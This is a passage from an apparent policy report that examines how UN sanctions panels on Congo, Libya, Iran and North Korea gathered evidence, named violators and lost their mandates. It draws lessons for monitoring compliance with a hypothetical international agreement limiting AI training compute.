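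The Angola panel of 2000 shows how hard corroboration is in practice. It required more than one source for everything, and for claims about political leaders it wanted direct evidence confirmed by two other credible sources. But it relied heavily on videotaped interviews with defectors from UNITA, the rebel movement under sanctions, who may well have shared the same rumours and grudges. Human Rights Watch complained that nobody had fully transcribed the tapes, which ran to more than 15 hours (Ricart, 2008, *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work*).

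Some experts who contributed to the *Compendium* wanted clear, public methods, partly because governments would then feel safer sharing information. Others feared that uniform rules would deprive panels of their flexibility and independence. Both concerns are reasonable, and a panel can address most of them by choosing its own standard and telling readers what it is.

The Libya report does this only in part. The panel promises "the highest achievable standard of proof". For attacks on civilians, it sets the standard at "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the same paragraph also uses "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower test. The panel finds "on a balance of probability" that SADAT, a Turkish military contractor, was active in Libya, which SADAT denied. It classes ship deliveries as either "confirmed" or "highly probable". Demanding more proof for graver charges is reasonable, but readers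 have to work out which test the panel applied to which charge.

### From draft to publication

The six Libya experts aimed for consensus. If they could not reach it, five could adopt a finding, but all six had to agree to recommend putting someone on the sanctions list. Requiring more agreement to propose a penalty than to make an accusation seems sensible. However, the panel's published rules do not say how to record a minority view, so a finding that one expert rejected would look the same as a unanimous one. Dissenters on other panels have sometimes lacked a good outlet too. The three Darfur experts who resigned in 2011 had to send the Council their own report.

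A finished report goes to the sanctions committee before the public sees it. The Libya committee received the 2021 report on 18 February and discussed it on 5 March, and the panel sent it to the Council three days later. One of Kapoor's interviewees said that neither a committee nor a single government can force a panel to change its text. But panels do make changes under pressure. A specialist told Kapoor that pressure to soften or sharpen a claim is common, especially from the Council's permanent members.

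Council members can also hold a report back. Journalists reported in April 2016 that Russia was blocking a Sudan report that linked an alleged war criminal to profits from gold. The report's record of correspondence ends in late November 2015, but the published document is dated 22 September 2016, almost ten months later. In 2012, Rwanda objected to the Congo panel's claim that it was linked to the M23 rebel group, but could not stop publication because it was not on the Council.

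### The Congo company list

At the Council's request, the five experts on the Congo panel of 2000–2003 studied how the plunder of the country's minerals and other resources was feeding its war. The panel was not strictly a sanctions panel, but its October 2002 report named companies and individuals that it thought should face financial restrictions or travel bans. It separately listed companies that it believed had broken the OECD guidelines for multinational enterprises, a government-backed code of business conduct. The report named about 160 parties in all.

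The panel published these names before it had a general procedure for hearing the other side. Critics said most of its findings came without supporting documents, and some of those named threatened to sue. In January 2003 the Council invited the named parties to respond, told the panel to show them its evidence on request, and urged governments to conduct their own investigations. The panel held meetings in Nairobi that March. Only 58 parties responded, a little over a third of those named, and the UN published their reactions in June.

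The panel then sorted the names into five groups for its final report in October 2003.

| Result | What it meant for a company |
|---|---|
| Resolved | The panel took its name off the list, in some cases after it agreed to be more open or to correct its conduct |
| Provisionally resolved | It still had to keep promises about corporate governance after the panel's mandate ended |
| Referred under the OECD guidelines | National offices responsible for the guidelines would update the case or look further |
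| Referred to a government | A government would investigate, or had asked for the panel's information |
| No reaction | Its name stayed on the list without comment |

The "resolved" label did not show whether a company was innocent. The panel warned that removing a company from the list did not invalidate its earlier findings, so a wrongly accused company could receive the same label as one that had changed its conduct. Silence was also hard to interpret, since a company might not have replied because it was guilty, because its lawyers advised against it, or because it no longer existed.

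A low standard of proof also produces more wrong accusations when the list is long. If each of 160 accusations is 80% likely to be right, about 32 will be wrong. A panel that hears replies can remove some of those errors before banks and journalists see them.

### Due process without a court

Ricart argues that naming a company in a panel's report can resemble a criminal charge, because it carries a stigma and may lead to frozen assets, travel bans or the loss of bank accounts. She derives a minimum standard from human rights treaties and national constitutions. A person should get a hearing before an official measure harms them, and be able to turn to an impartial body afterwards. She would extend the same protection to companies.

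The Congo panel responded that it was not a judicial body. It could not compel testimony and did not determine guilt. It named parties only where its information suggested they had a case to answer. Its chairman said the objective was "not to blame or condemn".

This answer is right about what a panel can prove. If panels had to meet a criminal standard without a court's powers, they would publish very little, and the best-hidden violators would benefit most. But the answer understates how much readers rely on a report. In its 2005 judgment against Uganda, the International Court of Justice relied on findings by the Congo panel and a Ugandan inquiry. Ricart argues that the court did not seriously assess how the panel had reached its findings. A bank deciding whether to keep a customer named in a report is likely to check even less closely.

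Letting the accused respond before publication would answer much of the criticism with few drawbacks. By 2021 the Libya panel normally did this, except where a warning might prompt someone to move assets, or might endanger a source or hinder humanitarian work. It also insisted on dealing directly with the person it accused, so that a government could not quietly answer for them.

Correcting published reports remains a weak point. Kapoor notes that a panel may drop an investigation for lack of evidence without clearing the people it has named. Several governments have asked for a way to update or correct published reports.

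### How the Libya panel built its cases

The Council imposed the Libya arms embargo, which covers weapons both entering and leaving the country, in February 2011. In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, whose forces controlled the east, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-backed Government of National Accord. Both sides' foreign supporters sent weapons. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported on the period from October 2019 to January 2021.

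The panel checked ships against a list of warning signs and treated a ship as suspicious only if it showed several. The Bana and the Single Eagle, which delivered military vehicles and air-defence guns to the Tripoli government's side, each showed ten. The Ana had displayed a false IMO number and changed its name twice. Crews made monitoring harder by pausing unloading during the 90 minutes of daylight when commercial satellites passed over, or by working at night behind stacked containers.

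Naval inspections could have established what the ships were carrying, if inspectors had been able to board. On 10 June 2020 the European Union's naval operation, IRINI, tried three times to inspect the Cirkin. Three Turkish frigates prevented the inspection, saying the ship was under their protection. The Cirkin docked at Misrata the next day and unloaded in secret with the port closed to other traffic. IRINI succeeded that September, when a German frigate boarded the tanker Royal Diamond 7 and found jet fuel bound for Benghazi, in Haftar's territory. Greece seized the cargo. The panel counted the fuel as military supplies because the quantities far exceeded what civil aviation in the east had historically needed.

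The panel monitored aircraft by combining flight-tracking websites, satellite images, confidential sources and the work of amateur plane spotters. Some Libyan airliners flew regularly between Türkiye and western Libya, but it was almost impossible to book a seat on them. The panel logged 89 flights into Libya by Turkish military cargo planes between May and December 2020, which could have carried about 2,300 tonnes in total if full. It treated the arrival of any foreign military aircraft as a breach in itself, so it did not have to know what the planes carried.

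A rule like that is far easier to monitor than one about cargo or intentions, but it can treat legitimate activity as a violation. After the October 2020 ceasefire, for example, a military plane might enter Libya to take equipment out, as the agreement required. The panel said it would be inappropriate to report such a flight as a violation, and wished governments would announce these flights in advance.

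Documents filled some of the gaps. In leaked letters, the Tripoli government's interior ministry asked for transfers of €70.4 million, €169.9 million and €169 million to SSTEK, a Turkish arms company. The letters mentioned only "specific necessities", which the panel judged were almost certainly military. In another case, the panel found mortar bombs with Haftar's forces, and the Serbian manufacturer confirmed supplying them to the United Arab Emirates.

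The panel's most elaborate case was Project Opus, a private plan to supply Haftar with helicopters, surveillance aircraft, boats and cyber specialists. It also provided for kidnapping or killing selected people. Three companies in the Emirates ran it: Lancaster 6 DMCC, L-6 FZE and Opus Capital Asset Limited FZE. Jordan learned of parts of the plan in June 2019 and suspended an auction of surplus helicopters, so the organisers hurriedly bought others. Haftar was unimpressed by the replacements and threatened the managers. Twenty team members fled to Malta in two inflatable boats, one of which they had to abandon on the way.

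The panel found, partly by inference, that Erik Prince, an American businessman, had helped to evade the embargo. Three aircraft owned by companies Prince controlled had gone to the operation before anyone had paid for them or done the usual checks, and the panel concluded that nobody else could have arranged the sale so quickly. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on the panel having correctly ruled out everyone else. The panel also found that Prince had proposed the operation to Haftar in Cairo that April. Prince has denied any involvement.

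### The states and companies it named

The panel found these eight states in breach of the embargo.

| State | Side it supplied | Examples from the panel's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Tripoli government | Frigates, air defences, drones, artillery and training |
| Qatar | Tripoli government | Six flights by military cargo planes |
| United Arab Emirates | Haftar | Armoured vehicles and fighter aircraft |
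| Russia | Haftar | Fighter and attack aircraft, an air-defence system |
| Jordan | Haftar | Armoured vehicles and officer training |
| Egypt | Haftar | Armoured vehicles |
| Syria | Haftar | A six-month course for helicopter pilots |
| United States | Neither | Flying a captured Russian-made air-defence system out of Libya |

On 1 July 2020, the panel offered the United States a chance to respond. The reply came more than six months later and contained nothing relevant.

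An AI monitor should avoid listing a violation in one place and the mitigating facts in another, as the panel did with one shipping company. Its table of confirmed violations includes the Japanese owner and operator of the Sunrise Ace, a ship that had carried more than 600 civilian off-road vehicles that Haftar's forces could fit with weapons. A note under a different table says the company could not reasonably have known that this would break the embargo. A reader who saw only the table of violations would group the company with those whose ships had carried artillery.

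The report called the embargo "totally ineffective" because the states supplying the two sides completely disregarded the sanctions and controlled the whole supply chain, which made shipments hard to detect or stop. That wording is a little too strong, since Greece seized one cargo and Jordan's decision disrupted the plans for Project Opus. But the main shipments got through and changed the war. Turkish air defences and drones ended Haftar's control of the air in early 2020, and his forces retreated from western Libya by the summer. The panel had plenty of evidence at the time and sent the committee 13 updates, so better detection alone would not have made the embargo effective.

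### What followed

The committee had still not decided on people and organisations whose names the panel had been submitting since 2018, and in the 2021 report the panel asked it to decide faster. None of the eight states appears to have faced a UN penalty for its part in the war, and two of them, Russia and the United States, could have vetoed one.

National and regional authorities did more. Malta seized 141 off-road vehicles on their way to Haftar. In September 2020, the European Union imposed its own sanctions on companies including Avrasya Shipping, which operated the Cirkin, and Med Wave Shipping, which owned the Bana. Two airlines that the panel had linked to flights for Haftar, Azee Air and Jenis Air, had their operating certificates suspended for six months.

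The airline suspensions achieved less than they might have because air operators often lease their planes, and the owner can hand them to another company. One Ilyushin cargo plane had three operators and three national registrations in 18 months. The panel therefore asked the Council to let the committee list individual aircraft, much as the Council had already done for ships. Listed aircraft would lose their registration and be barred from landing. The same reasoning would apply to AI chips, which a cloud company could lease to a new tenant as soon as monitors had named the old one.

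In January 2025 the Council exempted from the embargo some training intended to help reunite Libya's armed forces, and military aircraft on permitted tasks such as delivering aid. The aircraft exemption partly addressed the problem of innocent flights. In May 2026 the panel found five states in breach, including Egypt and Türkiye, which it had also named in 2021.

### The Kargu-2 passage

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a loitering munition, a small drone that flies around an area until it attacks by crashing into a target. The Libya panel mentioned it in its account of the 2020 retreat of Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity"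 with an operator, and so had "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The claims in this passage need different kinds of evidence. Photographs of wreckage could show that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. Showing that anyone had used it against a convoy would require witnesses or wreckage at the scene of an attack. To show that it had chosen its own target, an investigator would need something like the drone's software and flight records, a recording of radio signals during the attack, or testimony from the operator.

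The passage gives no date or place for an autonomous attack and does not mention a death from one. Its wording is also ambiguous. A weapon can attack without a data link if a person has already chosen the target, either by entering coordinates or by selecting a vehicle for it to follow. "Find" suggests that the Kargu-2 could search for a target by itself, but doesn't show that it did, and "remotely engaged" seems to suggest that a person controlled the attack.

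A single footnote gives the sources for the whole account of the fighting: confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses, the panel's own analysis and comments on social media. An annex contains a one-page infographic on the drone. The panel set itself a much stricter standard for investigating explosive attacks on civilians, which called for at least three kinds of evidence, such as two eyewitnesses, medical records, and images from two unrelated sources.

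The panel probably applied less scrutiny here because its legal finding did not depend on whether the drone was autonomous. Türkiye would have broken the embargo by supplying the Kargu-2 even if a person had controlled it throughout. The panel's list of companies that received its letters includes Türkiye's defence procurement agency, which did not reply, but not STM. STM later denied that the drone could select and attack a target without an operator's command.

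In late May 2021 journalists began reporting that a drone might have attacked people on its own for the first time. Some headline writers left out the "might", and some stories implied that the drone had killed someone. They treated a description of what the weapon could do as an account of what it had done. The panel is partly to blame, because it described the drone's capabilities so close to its account of events and called the drone a lethal autonomous weapon without explaining what it meant by that. Such an attack may have taken place, but the published evidence does not show that it did.

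For a panel on AI, technical descriptions of this kind would be the main finding. If the panel reported that a developer had trained a model above a legal limit, it would have to say whether it had seen the training records or only a building large enough for the training run.

### What an AI report should publish

A report on AI compliance should state the panel's confidence in each step of an accusation separately. The panel might be almost certain that a company controlled 12,000 chips, fairly sure that the chips had worked together for 60 days, and unsure what they had been computing. Readers could then see that the third step was the weakest, and journalists would have less excuse for reporting all three as a single finding.

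The report should also show how much its conclusion depends on uncertain figures. If those 12,000 chips could each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, 60 days at full speed would come to about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A single training run on them would exceed a limit of 10²⁵ if the chips averaged more than about 16% of their maximum speed. The panel could publish that threshold and say it had good evidence that the chips exceeded it, without revealing the actual figure, which would tell competitors how efficiently the company trains its models.

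The same approach would protect other trade secrets. An AI panel could report "at least 12,000 chips" without giving the exact number, and describe a customer's role without printing the contract. It would rarely need to disclose a model's design or training data. The Libya panel kept its most sensitive evidence in secure UN archives and offered the Council or the committee confidential annexes. An AI panel could not safely offer such annexes if rival governments sat on the committee. It would do better to let technical reviewers whom those governments accept examine the full file and publish whether they agreed with the panel's findings.

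Those reviewers would need to know that nobody had altered the file. The panel could publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that anyone with the file can compute but that does not reveal its contents. Even a small change to the file would produce a different hash.

The developer should see the passages about it before publication and have perhaps three weeks to reply. If the developer might delete records, the panel should have the cloud company preserve copies before showing it the passages. The reply should appear beside the accusation, and the developer should be able to show the reviewers confidential data and agree with them on a public summary. Drafts would need tight security, because anyone who knew that a large AI company was about to be accused could profit by betting against its shares.

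Companies that sold chips or rented out computing power in good faith should appear on a separate list from violators, or stay anonymous if naming them adds nothing. Experts who disagree with a finding should be able to publish their reasons. The agreement should fix a publication date that no government can postpone. If the panel later drops a case, it should announce that as prominently as the accusation, and say whether the company was cleared, changed its conduct or could not be investigated further.

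## Iran: from expert panel to procurement channel to disputed snapback

A fixed publication date is useful only if there are experts to write the report. On Iran, the Security Council first had a working panel, then no panel, and then a panel that formally existed but had no experts. The last change came through snapback, a procedure in which a veto restores sanctions instead of blocking them.

### The panel of 2010 to 2016

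Russia and China still supported sanctions on Iran in June 2010, when both voted for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1929 (2010)*. The resolution passed by 12 votes to two, with one abstention, and provided for up to eight experts to work for an initial year under the direction of the Iran sanctions committee. About 40% of that year had passed when the Secretary-General appointed the first experts in November, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 5 November 2010 from the Secretary-General* records.

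An investigation usually began when a state stopped a suspicious cargo and told the committee. The experts would then ask to inspect the goods and shipping papers, and work out who had ordered the goods. The UN Panel of Experts' *Final Report* (2011) lists its main sources as consultations with states and other experts, inspections of reported incidents, and states' accounts of how they were applying the sanctions. The panel therefore mostly saw what governments chose to show it. Its *Final Report of the Panel of Experts on Iran* (2013) noted that the committee had received only one report of Iranian arms transfers during the panel's term, and warned that this did not mean there had been no other transfers.

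Much of the panel's work concerned ordinary industrial goods. Carbon fibre, for example, is used in aircraft and bicycles, but also in missile casings and the rotors of centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *U.N. Panel Reports "Drastic" Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement* describes two shipments of carbon fibre from the United States, one of which reached Iran. The exporting states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed to control fibre of that grade.

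Other buyers chose goods that were on no control list. In 2012 and 2013, someone the panel called "Dr. B" bought vacuum pumps, pressure reducers and several kinds of valve from Germany and elsewhere. The goods went to Dr. B's company in the United Arab Emirates and then to front companies in Tehran that were buying for SBIG, an Iranian missile maker. The Wisconsin Project names eight of the fronts, some of which were on no country's warning list.

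A limit on AI chips that applied only above a certain performance threshold would invite the same tactic. Buyers could order more chips just below the threshold, so monitors would need to watch those sales too.

The best-known valve case concerned Arak, where Iran was building a reactor that could have produced plutonium. The valves came from Germany and India and travelled through Turkey and Azerbaijan, according to King's College London's *Illicit procurement of German and Indian valves*. The panel found that the buyers had used front companies in third countries and false end-user documents. Media reports conflict over whether India issued an export licence. King's College London points out that if India did issue one, the licensing officials failed to check properly, and if the manufacturer did not need one, the manufacturer failed to.

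Towards the end of its work, the panel noticed a "drastic" fall in the number of purchases that states reported. Iran may have been buying less, or governments may have withheld reports to protect the nuclear negotiations then under way. A panel that depends on states' reports has no good way to tell these explanations apart.

The panel seems to have worked together better than its North Korean counterpart. All eight experts signed both the UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2014) and its 2015 successor. But the panel's mandate was always short. Iran Watch's *Security Council Authorizes Expert Panel Helping to Monitor Sanctions on Iran* reproduces the 2011 renewal, which gave the panel one more year and asked for a mid-term report by November. The panel ended in January 2016, when the nuclear deal took effect.

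### Approving purchases without a panel

Under the deal, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 of July 2015, which replaced the earlier sanctions with a smaller set of restrictions that would expire over ten years.

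No committee or panel monitored these restrictions. The Secretary-General reported on them every six months, with help from a few Secretariat staff. These staff could examine evidence, and in 2020 the Secretary-General reported that missiles used against Saudi oil facilities in 2019 were of Iranian origin. But the staff's mandate was less clear than a panel's. When Western governments asked the Secretariat to examine the wreckage of Iranian drones in Ukraine in 2022, Russia argued that the Secretariat had no authority to do so and warned the Secretary-General not to send anyone.

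The main new control was the procurement channel. Anyone who wanted to sell Iran certain nuclear-related or dual-use goods needed advance approval, even if the goods were for a hospital or an oil refinery. For example, a German company would have needed approval to sell certain vacuum pumps to an Iranian drug manufacturer.

The company applied to the German government, which sent the proposal to the Council. The proposal had to describe the pumps, name the seller and buyer, give the address where the buyer would use them, and include an end-use certificate signed by an Iranian authority. The Secretariat passed it to a working group of the parties to the deal, including Iran, with an EU official as coordinator.

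The working group had 20 working days to review a case, and a member could ask for ten more. If no member disapproved, the group recommended approval. If any did, two members could refer the case to the deal's Joint Commission, which had ten working days to reach consensus. Otherwise the group recommended rejection.

The Council then had five working days to reject the recommendation by resolution, which would have needed nine votes and no veto. Otherwise, the recommendation took effect. The whole process, including the extra time and an appeal, was meant to take at most about ten weeks, a deadline Iraq's importers did not have in the 1990s.

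After delivery, Iran had to let the exporting state check that dual-use goods such as the pumps were at the location listed on the certificate. The IAEA could check goods designed specifically for nuclear use. This was an improvement on the inspections at Iraq's border.

States made little use of the channel, submitting about 50 proposals in ten years. Most won approval, a handful failed, and sponsors withdrew most of the rest. After the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, few large companies wanted to trade with Iran, even with UN approval.

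The small number of proposals could mean that Iran needed few controlled goods, or that its buyers were still using companies like Dr. B's. The old panel's eight members would have had the job of finding out which. The Secretariat could report what states told it, but it had no investigators with a mandate to trace a front company from Dubai to Tehran.

On the other hand, the channel gave Iran a lawful way to buy what it legitimately needed and made violations easier to define. Investigators no longer had to prove that an Iranian buyer wanted controlled pumps for centrifuges, because any sale of those pumps outside the channel was a breach. An AI agreement could use the same rule for chips, though its channel would have to handle far more applications. Ideally, the Security Council would have kept the panel as well, to look for sales that bypassed the channel.

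### How snapback reversed the veto

In 2015 Western governments worried that Iran might break the deal after sanctions ended, and that Russia or China would then veto new ones. The negotiators addressed this by changing what the Council would vote on.

Any state still in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another party. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing sanctions relief. If no member put forward a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If no resolution passed, the old sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could therefore ensure their return by vetoing the draft.

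The United States had already tried and failed to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other Council members said it had lost the right to do so. The Council's president took no action, the Secretary-General said he could not proceed while the legal position was uncertain, and the sanctions did not return. Snapback was therefore never fully automatic, because someone still had to accept that the trigger was valid.

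France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, sent their notification on 28 August 2025. South Korea, as Council president for September, introduced the required draft on the 8th (Security Council Report, 2025). Its single operative paragraph would have kept the old sanctions terminated (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2025).

When the Council voted on 19 September, only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria supported the draft, while nine members voted against it and two abstained. Before the vote, Russia said there was no legal, political or procedural reason to use snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. On 26 September, Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months to allow more time for diplomacy. Pakistan's representative said buying time was critically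 important, the United Nations reported, but this draft failed by the same count.

Both drafts fell well short of the nine votes they needed, so no veto was necessary. Snapback allows a single permanent member to impose sanctions against the wishes of the other 14 Council members, but in this case most of the Council wanted sanctions relief to end.

The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, when it was still the evening of 27 September in New York, so British officials date the restoration to the 28th. Six earlier resolutions came back into force. They impose an arms embargo, a ban on missile technology and asset freezes, and demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. The UN Secretariat put the committee's website and sanctions list back online.

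### Two accounts of the law

Russia, China and Iran hold that none of this had legal effect. At a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia argued that the three European states had themselves broken the deal by failing to deliver the economic benefits it promised Iran and by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023 (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026). Russia said that a party that breaks an agreement cannot use its remedies against others.

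Russia's second argument was that the Europeans never properly started the dispute process that the deal required parties to go through before taking a complaint to the Council. The Europeans say they started it in 2020. Russia concludes that their notification was void, that the vote of 19 September therefore had no effect, and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 as planned. Iran's ambassador told the Council in December 2025 that the resolution had "ceased to have any legal effect", as quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

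The European governments reply that they followed resolution 2231 step by step, and that they acted because Iran had gone far beyond the deal's limits on enrichment. Security Council Report explains that, in their view, only the paragraphs that suspended sanctions have lapsed and the rest of the resolution still applies. France also pointed out that the Secretariat and the IAEA treat the old resolutions as restored, and that states from several regions have been asking the committee for exemptions. Russia dismisses the Secretariat's actions as illegal, citing the Charter's rule that UN staff may not take instructions from governments.

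The European reading seems to fit the text better. Resolution 2231 required only that the notifying state believe there had been significant non-performance, and it set a clear timetable, which the Council followed. Russia's argument about past breaches would make the procedure nearly useless, since the parties to a failing agreement usually accuse each other of breaking it. The argument about the dispute process is stronger, because under the deal a complaining state was meant to try that process first, and the Europeans were relying on a complaint more than five years old.

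No court appears to have ruled on the question, and the Council cannot settle it because both sides have vetoes. In practice, two permanent members, both of which the United States accuses of military trade with Iran, do not consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

### What came back and what did not

After September 2025, only some parts of the sanctions system restarted, depending mostly on whose agreement each part needed.

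| Part of the system | What it needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | No resolution continuing relief | Returned in September 2025 |
| Committee website and sanctions list | Action by the Secretariat | Back online |
| Secretary-General's reports on resolution 2231 | Action by the Secretariat | Continued |
| Public Council meetings on the committee | Nine votes, with no veto | Held in March and June 2026, by 11 votes to two with two abstentions |
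| Requests to exempt frozen assets | No objection from any member | Nine went through by March 2026 |
| Committee's report to the Council | No objection from any member | Blocked by China and Russia in March |
| Changes to the sanctions list | No objection from any member | Blocked by China and Russia in April |
| Appointment of experts | No objection from any member | Blocked by China and Russia in April |
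| Committee chair | Agreement of all 15 members | None |
| Panel's mandate after the first year | Nine votes and no veto | Vetoed by Russia and China in September |

China and Russia could have blocked the exemption requests by objecting. Instead, they wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), and the requests passed. They may not have wanted to block them, since exemptions loosen the sanctions. The committee held no meetings in that period.

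The United States, which held the Council's presidency in March, drafted a committee report that did little more than state these facts. China and Russia objected to it and also blocked the Council's monthly programme of work because it included a briefing on the committee. The United States went ahead with the briefing without a report. Russia demanded a vote on the agenda and lost. Only China voted with it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

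The American representative then argued that by formally objecting to the report, Russia and China had shown that the committee "exists and is functional". This was clever but not very persuasive. A state can object to a document precisely because it thinks the body issuing it does not exist, and staying silent would be risky.

The UN Secretariat had advertised for experts and chosen candidates. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says China and Russia apparently rejected the candidates in April, along with an American request to update entries on the sanctions list. France and the United Kingdom called a closed meeting about this on 30 April, where most members seem to have repeated their earlier positions.

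In June the Council had the same argument over the agenda and the same vote. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, Liberia proposed that the Secretary-General have the Secretariat report temporarily until members could agree on the committee. This was sensible because the Secretariat had been reporting on Iran for a decade, but the Council does not appear to have taken it up.

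The dispute also hurt the panel's budget, because UN budget advisers treated its slow start as a reason not to fund the experts.

### The vetoes of September 2026

Snapback had restored resolution 1929 along with its weaknesses, including the panel's fixed term. The mandate would expire on 26 September 2026 unless the Council renewed it, and any permanent member could veto a renewal. Anadolu reports that France argued the restored resolution legally required the Council to act. Russia replied that there was no resolution to renew.

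The Russian and Chinese vetoes on 17 September ended a mandate under which nobody had ever worked. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) attributes the year without experts to the rule that members must agree on them by consensus. In practice, the panel had failed long before the vetoes, which removed the chance of reviving it if relations improved.

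In March, the United States told the Council that Russia had bought drones and short-range missiles from Iran and had supplied it with attack helicopters earlier in the year. By then the United States was at war with Iran, having begun strikes with Israel on 28 February. Its claims may well be right, but there was no working UN panel to check them for governments that had doubts.

After the vote, the United States said it would stop trying to establish the panel and focus on getting a committee chair and updating the sanctions list. Russia and China can block both too. On 1 October the British ambassador told the General Assembly that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every state, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). The ambassador also conceded that losing the panel would make the committee's job harder, at a time when IAEA inspectors could not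 get into key Iranian sites. The same day, the United States called for a monitoring body of willing states, as Massoud (2026) reports in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

The Secretary-General's reports have outlasted the other monitoring arrangements. The Council debated the latest one, covering June to December 2026, on 7 December, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Iran says he has no mandate to write them, but its objection has not stopped them because he needs no one's approval.

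### An automatic penalty needs an automatic monitor

Snapback's designers expected a veto of any attempt to restore sanctions and made sure it could not succeed. They left the committee and panel under the ordinary rules, perhaps because Russia and China had been cooperating with both for years by 2015.

An AI agreement might well copy snapback's reversed vote, for example by suspending a member's chip licences 30 days after a formal complaint unless the other members voted to continue them. The suspended member would then have a strong reason to buy chips through front companies, so monitors would have to be at work from the first day. If they still needed a new mandate, staff and budget, the member's allies could stop anyone from checking compliance while leaving the penalty in place.

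The monitors' mandate should therefore continue until the members vote to end it. If it had to be renewed every year, a ten-year job would require nine renewals. Even if each had a 90% chance of success, the mandate would have only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of lasting the full ten years.

Experts should stay in post until their successors arrive, and an independent director should be able to fill a vacancy if the members have not agreed on anyone within, say, 60 days. Keeping a small staff at work while the penalties are suspended would also help. The Iran panel had been gone for more than nine years when snapback revived it, so it had no experts whose contracts could be extended. Even in 2010, when all the permanent members were in favour, appointing the first experts took five months.

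Members could pay two years' costs into a reserve when they joined. The monitors could draw on it whenever a budget was late, and no member could use a dispute over appointments as a reason not to pay.

The agreement should also say who decides whether a complaint is valid. In 2020 the Secretary-General declined to act on a disputed notification, and in 2025 his staff acted on one. Both decisions were defensible, but neither he nor his staff had clear authority to make them. A small panel of judges, chosen when the agreement begins, could rule within two weeks on whether the complaining state had followed the procedure, without needing to decide whether the accusation was true.

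A serious objection to copying snapback at all is that it lets a single state impose the penalty. The United States could use a weak complaint to cut Chinese developers off from chips for commercial reasons. If the agreement covered Chinese minerals or factories, China could do the same to American firms that depend on them. Requiring the technical monitors to find a probable breach first would reduce this danger, but governments would fight harder over appointments because control of the monitors would matter more.

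Automatic monitoring could not have made Russia and China enforce sanctions they considered void, or answer the panel's letters. But eight paid experts could have inspected goods that other states seized, studied satellite images, and written to manufacturers in Germany or Japan. They would probably have published two reports by September 2026.

The United States and China might not accept such terms. All 15 Council members voted for snapback in 2015, when Iran's sanctions relief was immediate and the penalty was a distant possibility that would fall on Iran. In an AI agreement, the United States and China, as the two largest developers, would be voting for a penalty that might fall on them, after having seen snapback used against Iran.

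## Monitoring outside the UN after the North Korea panel ended

A veto can end a UN panel, but governments can still investigate together and publish their findings. Eleven governments have done this for North Korea since October 2024 through the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT).

### The veto of March 2024

The Council had renewed the North Korea panel unanimously for 14 years. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted to renew it again, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, Russia argued that the sanctions were out of date and a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans, and that the panel published biased information drawn from newspaper headlines and poor photographs. Russia had wanted to tie the renewal to a one-year limit on the sanctions themselves.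 Any permanent member, including Russia, could then have ended the sanctions by vetoing an extension.

Other members thought Russia was protecting itself, because the panel had begun investigating Russia's purchases of North Korean arms. South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The timing supports this explanation. Russia had called for a review of the sanctions in 2018, according to the Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025). It still voted for the panel in each of the next five years, and the arms shipments began in 2023.

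Talks to save the panel failed, NK News reported, and it disbanded on 30 April. That month three of its experts went to Ukraine to investigate the missile that hit Kharkiv in January. They reportedly told the sanctions committee that the missile was North Korean and that its transfer to Russia broke the arms embargo.

### Eleven governments

The MSMT's members are the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2024), published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, says they aim to help states apply the UN sanctions by publishing "information based on rigorous inquiry". A Steering Committee of the 11 governments first met in Washington in February 2025. *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) Steering Committee Inaugural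 Meeting Joint Statement*, published by New Zealand's foreign ministry, MFAT, says they will also publicise successful enforcement.

The MSMT's evidence comes mainly from its member governments and public sources. Neither those statements nor the first report explains how the MSMT chooses subjects, who writes its reports, or whether one government can remove a finding that the other ten support.

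### The report on Russia

*Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia*, published by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on 29 May 2025, continued the inquiry that Russia's veto had cut short. The MSMT reported that Russian ships had carried up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea in 49 shipments between January and mid-December 2024. North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 11,000 troops that year. Russia supplied North Korea with at least one modern air-defence vehicle, and with data that helped make its missiles more accurate.

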